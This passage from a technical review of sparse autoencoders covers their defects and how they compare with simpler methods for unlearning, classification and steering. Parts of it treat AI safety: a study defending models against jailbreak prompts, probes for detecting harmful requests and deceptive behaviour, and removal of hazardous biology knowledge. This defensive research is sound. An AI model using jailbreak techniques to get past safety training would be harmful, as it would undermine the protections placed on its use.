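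The repair improved the model's predictions much less. The model's normal perplexity was about 38, and substituting the SAE's reconstruction at layer 5 raised it to 68. The repaired SAE still raised it to 62, so suppression caused only part of the damage. The derivation also implies that a feature's frequency shouldn't matter, but it did in Wright's measurements.

Statisticians already knew this suppression effect from the Lasso, a form of regression with the same kind of penalty. One remedy, from 2009, was to select variables with the penalty and then refit without it, much as Wright did. Google DeepMind's Gated SAE came ten weeks after Wright's post and applied the penalty only to the choice of which latents fire. According to *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the workshop version of the Gated SAE paper, this solved the problem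 in models of up to 7 billion parameters and halved the number of active latents needed for a similar reconstruction. TopK SAEs also avoid suppression, because they have no such penalty.

### Missing features and harmful errors

OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on the moves of Othello games, and linear probes can read the state of the board from its activations. Robert Huben, from Cunningham's team, trained a version of OthelloGPT and probed for 192 facts, such as whether a given square was empty or held an enemy piece. Probes detected 180 of them well, but an SAE with 1,024 latents had good detectors for only nine, all about whether a square was empty.

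Readers objected that Huben's model failed to predict a legal move 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original, and that the SAE looked undertrained. Some also doubted that the model's later layers used the state of single squares, since its task was to predict legal moves. Huben raised the count to 33 of 180 by training on earlier layers and giving the encoder and decoder separate weights. But MATS scholars had got very similar results from the original model, so the weakness of Huben's model does not explain the failure. Even the higher count is a poor result on concepts that a simple probe detects, and it shows that an SAE can have many readable latents and still lack the ones a researcher wants.

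Later in March, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE reconstruction error was harmless noise. Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's activations with SAE reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the originals. If the error were harmless noise, the two substitutions should have had similar effects. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, and suppression was not the cause. SAEs on attention outputs did better, with a ratio of 0.9 to 1.7.

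Gurnee didn't know why. One possible reason is that a random error mostly disturbs directions the model doesn't use, whereas an SAE's error contains whatever its dictionary lacks, including things the model uses. The size of the gap also depends on how one chooses the random points, and by September 2024 other researchers had proposed an improved baseline. But Gurnee's warning was serious because the field was competing on reconstruction, and reducing the error further might not make an SAE more faithful to the model.

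The errors are also systematic. In October 2024, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* followed up on Gurnee's result by trying to predict the error from the original activation. In the published version, a linear formula could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same pieces of text as smaller ones. Adding latents therefore reduces the error without much changing where it falls, and nobody has found a general fix.

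### Why sparsity merges features

Suppose two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, always occur together, each with strength 1. An SAE that accurately gives each feature its own latent has strengths that add up to 2. An SAE with one merged latent, pointing along (f₁ + f₂)/√2, has a total strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the L1 penalty favours the merged latent. Limiting L0 also favours merging, because it reduces the number of active latents from two to one.

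In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (22 February 2024), Till argued that feature splitting could be a product of the training loss and so give little information about the model's concepts. Bricken and colleagues had found separate latents for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing. Till suggested that the model might have just three features here, for the word "the", mathematics and physics, and that a larger SAE would use its spare latents on common combinations of them.

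In March 2024, Anders and colleagues tested the idea on four artificial features arranged in two pairs (*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*). Each input contained one feature from each pair, like the coloured shapes in Lewis Smith's example, and the SAEs mostly learned latents for the combinations. A commenter pointed out that the two features always had equal strength in the first data set, so the combinations were the natural features, and Anders agreed. The second data set had a similar flaw. The best evidence came from a version in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature, where SAEs found the single features more often but still not reliably. Anders's team also tried Till's proposal to penalise latents that point in similar directions, but it didn't help.

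### Absorption

Two features that always occur together are arguably one feature. The more damaging case is a hierarchy, in which a specific feature always brings a general one with it but the general one also occurs alone. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, built a simple example. The general feature was present in 25% of inputs, and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. An SAE could handle them in two ways:

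| | Strengths when only the general feature is present (20% of inputs) | Strengths when both are present (5%) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.30 |
| Specific latent absorbs the general feature | 1 | 1.41 | 0.27 |

Both options use two latents and reconstruct every input exactly, but the second has the lower penalty. Training therefore stops the general latent from firing whenever the specific one does. Chanin and colleagues saw this in an SAE trained on four features in 50 dimensions, with one latent per feature. The features were perpendicular, so superposition cannot have been the cause. When the same features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four.

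The same pattern appeared in Gemma Scope. Latent 6510 in a layer-3 dictionary seemed to detect tokens that start with S. It fired on most of them but not on "short", although a linear probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085 fired on variants of "short". Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount to the "starts with S" direction.

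To check whether the model relied on latent 1085, the team switched it off, which greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S as the answer. Switching it off had little effect when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent, so latent 1085 was carrying the information that the first latent should have carried.

Splitting alone is less of a problem than absorption. Another Gemma Scope dictionary had one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l, and anyone who wants all the L tokens can use both. Absorption leaves gaps that a latent's description doesn't predict. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples for latent 6510 would wrongly conclude that it detected every word starting with S. A latent for deception could have similar gaps, possibly in important cases.

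Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, but no width or sparsity eliminated it. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases in which the main latents do not fire at all and a single other latent takes over. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, posted in October 2024, described a milder form, in which the general latent fires weakly. It also showed that absorption can occur when the general feature usually, but not always, accompanies the specific one.

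### Latents made of other latents

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues had found merging with a different method a month before the absorption paper, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (2024). They trained a second, smaller SAE on the 49,152 directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small, instead of on activations. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and energy, and words that start with a capital E.

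The explanation is similar to the one for absorption. If the model represents Einstein as German, the Einstein latent can include the direction for "German", so a separate latent doesn't have to fire. An ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents gave similar breakdowns, and some of the parts had no clear meaning. Bussmann and colleagues did not conclude that their second SAE had found truly indivisible features, or that SAEs were useless.

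In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added a second test, stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They concluded that the smaller dictionaries were both incomplete and not atomic. The first post on stitching dates from 13 July 2024, so some of this evidence came out shortly before Gemma Scope. Together with Lewis Smith's critique of August 2, it undermined the hope that a large enough SAE would give a unique list of a model's concepts. It did less to weaken the case that SAEs would be useful, since a latent for Einstein can be useful even if it has parts.

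### What Matryoshka SAEs fixed

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are the most successful response to absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a design that puts the latents in a fixed order and trains several reconstructions at once. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) sets out, each uses only the first m latents:

x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b

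Here zᵢ is the strength of latent i, dᵢ is its direction and b is the offset. The training loss includes the error of every x̂⁽ᵐ⁾, from the shortest list to the full dictionary.

This increases the error when a general latent fails to fire. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the shortest list, the latent for "short" appears only in longer lists, and the activation is f₁ + f₂, with both features at strength 1. The shortest list leaves a squared error of 1 if the general latent fires and 2 if it doesn't, because the latent for "short" isn't available to reduce the error. The protection works only when some list includes the general latent but not the specific one.

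In an artificial test with a feature hierarchy, an ordinary SAE showed absorption and the Matryoshka version avoided it. In the conference version of the paper, the Matryoshka SAE also showed much less absorption on Gemma-2-2B, though its reconstruction was slightly worse, as in SAEBench.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss does not make the same latents reappear from one training run to the next. The extra reconstructions also need more compute. *Feature Hedging* (2025) found that SAEs with too few latents mixed correlated features together, and that the problem was worse in narrower dictionaries. The smaller dictionaries nested inside a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, so they are exposed to this problem. The paper proposed an improved variant of the Matryoshka SAE.

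Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE also mixes correlated features when its L0, the average number of latents active per input, is too low or too high. They judged that most commonly used SAEs had an L0 that was too low. Some merging in the 2024 dictionaries may therefore have come from the L0 settings researchers chose, encouraged by a metric that favored fewer active latents.

### Different text, different seeds

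An SAE has a limited number of latents, and it learns them for what is common in its training text. Templeton and colleagues had already observed this with the London boroughs. On 7 November 2024, Connor Kissane and co-workers described SAEs as "highly dataset dependent" in a case study of the refusal direction, which chat models use to represent that they should refuse a request.

Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat version of Gemma had a related weakness, because the team trained them on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any replies from the model. Smith and colleagues later fine-tuned these SAEs on real chats, which closed about half the gap between the SAEs and linear probes at detecting harmful requests. Training from scratch on chats worked about as well. The defect is therefore easy to reduce, but only for someone who knows in advance which text matters. This weakens the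 claim that an SAE has to be trained only once.

Changing the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights changes which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in seed. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on one component of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents had a counterpart under a different seed. The pattern held across three language models and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs, which avoid suppression, were less stable than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete and universal list of what the model uses.

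Later work makes the 30% figure less alarming. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually and often respond to rare words or spellings. They tend to lie in regions of activation space that do recur. For example, two SAEs might learn the same plane but different pairs of directions within it, in which case the difference is partly in how they represent the same information.

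Some of the instability also comes from stopping training too early. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that in a small transformer trained on arithmetic, reconstruction, the usual score, stopped improving after 20 passes through the data, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly found that an SAE's scores can converge without its latents becoming reproducible. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets the goal of getting the same dictionary from every run, but no standard method yet guarantees this.

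### Evidence that features persist

The strongest challenge to this picture of unstable, endlessly splitting latents came in October 2026. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, started from the assumption that a model's representations really are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" features. They proved that, under certain conditions, an SAE that is too small for all the atoms still recovers the most common ones. An SAE with m latents recovers atom i if

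pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain the atom, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the SAE recovers rarer atoms. The result requires a suitable level of sparsity. In its basic form, it also requires that any two atoms sometimes appear without each other, but a second theorem covers hierarchies.

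Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

The first prediction was that latents in small SAEs would persist in all larger ones. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. The second was that SAEs trained on different text would overlap, and pairs of them shared 26–59% of their directions. PCA directions, which depend heavily on the data, mostly had no matches, and the share that matched never exceeded 15%.

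The third and most surprising prediction was that large enough SAEs should recover general and specific features together, so a general feature that disappears through splitting should return in a still larger dictionary. For texts starting with the letter "a", the best general latent got worse as the SAE grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest. This is consistent with merging, which helps only when the number of active latents is tightly limited, and with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's conclusion that L0 was often too low.

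These results are compatible with the earlier ones. The 70% figure covers mostly common features and measures how often a small dictionary's directions appear in larger ones. The 30% that Paulo and Belrose reported comes from comparing two large dictionaries full of rare latents, and Peng and colleagues also found that common features were more likely to persist. With different text, however, their match rates were lower, leaving 41–74% of directions unmatched.

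The conflict over SAE width is sharper. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs, whereas Peng and colleagues expect it to disappear once an SAE is wide enough. Both could be right if the Gemma Scope dictionaries, at 16,000 and 65,000 latents, were in the middle range where general features temporarily disappear. Checking this would require similar tests on the token-by-token activations of language models, since embedding models may be an easier case. Results from random transformers also suggest that matching latents could reflect patterns in text as well as a model's own concepts.

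### Who reported the defects, and what changed

Most of the people who reported these defects were trying to make SAEs work. Wright was a MATS scholar supervised by Sharkey. Joseph Bloom, who released the SAEs that Gurnee tested, co-wrote the meta-SAE post and the absorption paper. Sharkey and Nanda also co-wrote the meta-SAE post, and Smith worked on SAEs too. Anders, a physics postdoc, was more of an outsider but built on Bloom's code.

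Readers noticed the criticism. In a November 2024 copy of LessWrong's index, Smith's critique had 218 points, more than any other SAE post except the announcement of "Towards Monosemanticity".

The reports changed how people built SAEs. Nine LessWrong posts from March to August 2024 link to Wright's report, including Google DeepMind's April update, and Gemma Scope used a design that avoids suppression. Absorption became one of SAEBench's metrics within three months of being reported, and Matryoshka SAEs appeared in the same month as the benchmark. Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs that Google DeepMind had already released, so the release could not have taken their result into account.

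Till had already partly described the mechanism in February 2024, noting that if one latent learned a combination of features, the latents for the separate features would have to learn *not* to fire when the combination appeared. Nobody showed how much this mattered in a language model until September. Gurnee's result seems to have had less influence on priorities. Nanda gave feedback on Gurnee's post in March, yet in July his team presented JumpReLU mainly as an improvement in reconstruction at a given sparsity.

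The defects did not slow the work down, since the busiest quarter for SAE posts came after five of the defects were public. Researchers could reasonably treat each one as an engineering problem, especially since a fix for suppression had arrived in ten weeks. A list of defects also couldn't settle whether SAEs were good enough to be useful. Smith and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones.

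## Tests against simpler methods on practical tasks

Between October 2024 and March 2025, several groups ran the comparisons that had been missing since 2023. They tested SAEs on tasks that other methods could already do, such as removing knowledge from a model, detecting a property of a text or steering a model's answers, and scored both on the same data. SAEs mostly did worse, and some of their early advantages shrank or disappeared once researchers improved the baseline. Later work found settings where SAEs did better, but usually when researchers used labelled data to choose the latents.

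### Removing dangerous knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biology. They started with a benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions and, to exclude lucky guesses, kept only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. This left 172 questions for the older model.

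The researchers looked for latents that fired often on text about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia, then clamped them to a negative value wherever they fired. One latent responded to natural selection and adaptation. With this latent set to zero, the model still correctly answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats with over 99% confidence. With it set to about −20, the model was just as confident in a wrong answer, and its predictions on ordinary text barely changed.

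The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a few layers to distort the model's activations on dangerous text and preserve them elsewhere. On Gemma-2-2B, clamping 10 to 20 latents could remove about as much knowledge as RMU, but it did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history. However, it seemed to damage the model's predictions on web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAE training or their way of intervening needed to change substantially.

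Part of the RMU baseline's score may reflect a damaged ability to answer questions, since the older Gemma model chose option A on 62% of questions after RMU, compared with 25% before. In a control experiment on the SAE method, the team kept the chosen latents as triggers but pushed the activations in random directions whenever those latents fired. This worked much worse on Gemma-2-2B but just as well on the older model, so the latents there may only have been detecting biology, which a probe can also do.

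Other researchers continued to work on unlearning with SAEs. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (March 2025) defended the approach, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) proposed another SAE method for removing knowledge.

### Anthropic's early classifiers

Early results on detection were more hopeful. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on either SAE latents or the model's raw activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They scored each classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

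The latents matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on synthetic prompts, provided that the classifier used each latent's highest value in the prompt. Raw activations did slightly better on a data set labelled "human". The SAE's biggest advantage was on synthetic prompts translated into other languages and encodings, where it scored 0.96 and raw activations scored 0.90.

This was evidence of better generalisation, but it came from one subject and from SAEs trained on extra biology text. The result on the human data matters more for a filter meant to catch real users. The team presented the work as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline. It also suggested that a more flexible way of combining information across tokens might improve both kinds of classifier.

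### A pool of methods on 113 data sets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of detection in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 data sets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, judging whether one sentence implies another, and telling human text from ChatGPT's. They took the activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and the SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each data set, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

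They did not expect SAEs to win with plentiful, balanced data, because an SAE loses some of the information in an activation. Their hypothesis was that a short list of meaningful latents would help when a probe has trouble finding the right direction. They therefore tested four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Pool of methods with and without SAE probes |
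| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Pool of methods with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test inputs unlike the training inputs, on 8 data sets | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

For each data set, the team trained every baseline, picked the one that did best on validation data (labelled examples held back for this choice), and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes added to the baselines. The change in the test score measures what a practitioner who chooses methods this way would gain from having SAEs available.

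This comparison favors SAEs in one respect, because they could do worse on most data sets and still help by doing better on a few. Choosing the method on validation data also keeps luck from being counted as improvement. Suppose two equally good methods have independent random errors in their test scores, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Someone who instead reports the better test score on each data set will see an average gain of about 0.006 from adding the second method, even though it contributes nothing.

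With plentiful data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 data sets, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, it chose SAE probes on up to 40 data sets, but the average still didn't improve. Logistic regression also beat the SAE probe under label noise and covariate shift. These two tests compared the SAE probe with logistic regression alone, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and so couldn't be used to choose between methods.

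One latent that failed under covariate shift detected the phrase "living room". Its AUROC was 0.99 on English text but fell to 0.64 when the team translated the test sentences into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Anthropic's SAE had handled translation better than raw activations, so latents evidently differ in how well they carry over to other languages. A short description such as "mentions of living rooms" doesn't show whether a latent will carry over.

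Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs had better reconstruction, but they did only slightly better on this task when data was plentiful, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### How stronger baselines removed the gains

Anthropic's positive result depended on combining information from the whole prompt, whereas the main tests on the 113 data sets used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried Anthropic's approach on 60 of their data sets. SAE probes that used each latent's highest value across the prompt beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token.

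But the SAE could now read the whole text while its rivals could not. Anthropic had given its baseline similar access by taking the highest value of each coordinate of the activation. This is a poor way to use raw activations, since single coordinates have no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, which learns two vectors, q and v:

score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), with wₜ proportional to exp(xₜ · q)

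Here xₜ is the activation at token t, the vector q determines the token weights, which add up to 1, and the vector v detects the property of interest. With this probe among the baselines, the SAE's win rate fell to 8.7%.

SAE latents also pointed to flaws in two data sets, but the team later found both flaws with ordinary logistic regression. One latent appeared to find errors in CoLA, a well-known data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of CoLA's labels were wrong. Another latent, which fired on punctuation, revealed that the ChatGPT texts in a different data set were more likely to end in a full stop. The CoLA latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, though the two were about equal overall.

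In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the paper's lead authors, signing as Subhash and Josh, recalled being repeatedly misled by promising SAE results that disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline. They had wanted SAEs to win, and they still found it considerably easier to spot flaws in data with SAEs because tools such as Neuronpedia already existed.

A reader of that post objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse than a probe on this test. If the model doesn't represent a concept as a single direction at layer 20, no latent there can match it, but a probe can still combine hundreds of weak clues. The team had chosen layer 20 because the baselines did best there on average. Testing every method at several layers would have been fairer, although one reply doubted it would make a big difference. The objection is a good reason not to use the result to judge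 whether SAEs find a model's own concepts, but the probe would still be the better tool for someone who needs a detector.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on recognising harmful requests in forms the classifier had not seen before, because they thought SAEs had an advantage on this task. They expected an ordinary probe, which they called dense because it uses the whole activation, to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents might ignore those patterns and generalise better.

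The experiment used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The out-of-distribution examples came from different data sets and included harmless requests that looked harmful and jailbreak attempts that were absent from the training data.

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fit the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did clearly worse than the dense probe out of distribution. The team had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed only about half of the gap.

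Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded information. When the team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, AUROC fell by less than 0.003 on familiar data. On out-of-distribution requests, it fell by 0.048 with the original Gemma Scope SAE and by 0.039 with a fine-tuned one.

The team's other possible explanations were that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE might represent misleading patterns just as well as relevant ones. In hindsight, they were less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe at detecting it.

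Two features of the experiment limit what one can conclude from it. The dense probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could at best have tied. The SAE had also helped the team clean the training data. An early version contained questions only among the harmless requests, which Smith and colleagues noticed because a latent for question marks separated the classes so well. They removed such differences before the final comparison; otherwise the dense probe would probably have learned them. They thought they could plausibly have found these differences without an SAE, given more time.

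Apollo Research also reported that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. These parallel results contributed to the DeepMind team's decision to work on other things.

### Personal data

In a later reply, Nguyen and colleagues at Goodfire argued that earlier tests might underestimate SAEs in practice, because they had mostly used clean labels and data that changed little between training and use. The team worked on detecting personal data for the Japanese company Rakuten, and in its own tests SAE probes did better except on English-only data.

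The criticism applies to most of the 113 data sets. It applies less to the DeepMind experiment, which was designed around a change in the data, and Kantamneni and colleagues had also tested flipped labels and shifted inputs. But the result matches Anthropic's finding that latents helped most across languages. Detecting personal data is also a real commercial need, so this is one of the better pieces of evidence that SAE probes are sometimes worth using.

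### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detection and steering. They took 500 concepts for each test from the automated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, and had a language model generate 144 training examples for each concept, half of them positive. They tested each method at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B.

For steering, a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

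score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignore the question.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which learns edits to activations | – | 0.741 |
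| Full fine-tuning, smaller model only | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA, which trains small added weight matrices | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. This simple method had mostly failed for Templeton and colleagues when they had only a handful of examples. With 72 positive and 72 negative examples, it beat SAEs on both tasks, though not by much at steering, where it won 59% of comparisons with the SAE. Prompting beat the SAE in 94.5% of steering comparisons.

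The concepts came from the SAE's own list of latent descriptions, so each had a latent that was supposed to match it. Many of the descriptions must have been poor, because choosing the latent with labelled examples instead raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that automated descriptions tend to focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explained the SAE's poor results. Even with the better choice of latent, the SAE only matched a classifier that counted words. That classifier's high score also suggests that the synthetic examples were fairly easy to tell apart.

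Choosing better latents did not improve steering. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, was worse at steering than the SAE. A direction can separate two kinds of text because it correlates with a concept, even if the model doesn't use that direction to write about the concept. So the detection results don't show whether SAEs could steer well if their latents were chosen differently.

### Choosing latents for steering

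Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench in May 2026. They thought the latents had the wrong labels, and used posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", to find better labels. For each latent, they measured how well its activity predicted each tag. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts and latents that seemed likely to affect the model's output, and took the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent.

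Gemma-2-9B scored far higher with these latents than the SAEs did in the original benchmark. On several forums it matched the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had reported, but prompting still scored higher. In one example, the researchers amplified a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly. This response scored 1.5 out of 2.

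The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts, and the researchers didn't retrain LoRA on the new ones. Prompting also improved on the new labels, which suggests that they were easier. Selecting the best 50 pairs shows that some latents steer well, but someone who wants to steer toward a particular concept can't just pick from the strongest ones. The researchers pointed out that SAE steering mostly caught up with prompting on the rating for expressing the concept, so easier labels can't explain the whole improvement.

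The method also steered Llama-3.1-8B poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen called steering with latents a form of controlled damage. They considered it more useful in research, where it can confirm what a latent does, than in a product.

### Suppressing regular expressions

One of the first practical successes came from a 2024 project by Adam Karvonen and co-workers with the company Tilde Research. A customer was using a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program unusual inputs to find bugs, and wanted the tests to avoid regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. The company had already tried and given up on better prompts and on having a second model rewrite the answers. Marks thought the project might be the first use of SAEs on a problem that researchers had not invented.

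The team used SAE latents to detect when the model was about to write a regular expression and to steer it away. This worked better than using directions from supervised probes and had fewer side effects. Marks was a little surprised that labelled data had been an obstacle at all, and suspected that someone good at generating synthetic examples could train a probe that beat the SAE latents. A commenter suggested an even simpler method: checking the output for regular expressions and regenerating those lines.

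Smith and colleagues considered the application somewhat niche, because "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily. That does limit how far the result generalises, but the SAE succeeded where the customer's own attempts had failed. A method can be useful because it is convenient, even if an expert could eventually get the same result another way.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports a less convincing positive result. It found that partly suppressing SAE latents removed concepts more precisely than partly suppressing a model's own neurons, but neurons are the same easy baseline used in 2023.

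### Defending against jailbreaks

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, February 2026) made the strongest case for SAE steering. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The team, mostly at Apple, collected 2,020 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request on its own and the same request inside a jailbreak. They compared the latents on the words that both versions shared and used statistical tests to find latents that the jailbreak consistently changed. They then shifted those latents back when the model was in use.

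The safety score measures how well the model withstood attacks, and utility covers its knowledge, instruction-following and fluency. The table gives safety scores out of 100, with the change in average utility in parentheses. For the two steering methods, it shows results at the setting that gave the highest safety score without lowering any utility measure by more than 10 points.

| Model | No defence | SAE steering | Dense steering | Reminder in the prompt | Adversarial fine-tuning |
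|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 63.3 (−3.4) | 60.4 (−3.7) | 60.1 (+0.6) | 91.3 (−8.7) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.5 (−3.9) | 70.1 (−3.7) | 63.8 (−0.2) | 99.3 (−23.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 74.1 (−3.9) | 67.4 (0) | 77.3 (0) | 99.8 (−48.3) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 70.4 (−5.3) | 57.3 (−4.0) | 64.1 (+0.4) | 79.5 (−1.7) |

Dense steering takes the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt and adds it directly to the model's activations. SAE steering beat it on all four models, though only slightly on Gemma-2-9B. The advantage was larger against an attack that adapts to the model's replies. When utility was allowed to fall by at most 25 points, SAE steering raised Llama's safety against this attack from 17 to 67, while dense steering raised it only to 18.

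Other defences beat SAE steering in some tests. In the table, a short reminder to behave responsibly made Llama safer than SAE steering did, without reducing utility. On Qwen, adversarial fine-tuning did better on both safety and utility, though it used about twice as much training data. Against the adaptive attack, OpenAI's moderation filter made every model safer than SAE steering did under the 10-point limit. But the utility scores didn't count harmless requests that the filter might block, and SAE steering could increase safety further if users accepted a larger loss of utility.

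The mathematics of the method shows what the SAE contributed. Suppose S is the set of chosen latents, α is the steering strength, Δᵢ is the average shift for latent i and dᵢ is its direction. The decoder is a weighted sum of directions, and the method adds the reconstruction error back, so everything cancels except

new activation = x + α Σ Δᵢdᵢ, summed over i in S

Because the sum is a fixed vector, Assogba and colleagues could compute it once and discard the SAE, which otherwise made the steering step 13 to 29 times slower. They used the SAE only to find a good direction from pairs of prompts, and that direction was better than the simple average. They didn't test whether a method such as ReFT-r1, which learns its direction from labelled examples, could find an equally good one.

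The direction also depended little on readable latents. Good results often required tens or hundreds of latents. For Llama, the 25 highest-ranked included latents with descriptions about musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java code, and the researchers found it hard to explain the defence by interpreting them. But the filtering was essential, because ranking latents only by how much they changed made the results much worse.

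### What using labels concedes

In AxBench, picking useful latents by their descriptions alone worked poorly. Most of the better results came from people who used labelled data instead. Anthropic used harmful and harmless prompts, Jørgensen and Hansen used Stack Exchange tags, and the jailbreak defence used matched pairs of prompts. Farrell and colleagues also needed one collection of text for the model to forget and another for it to retain.

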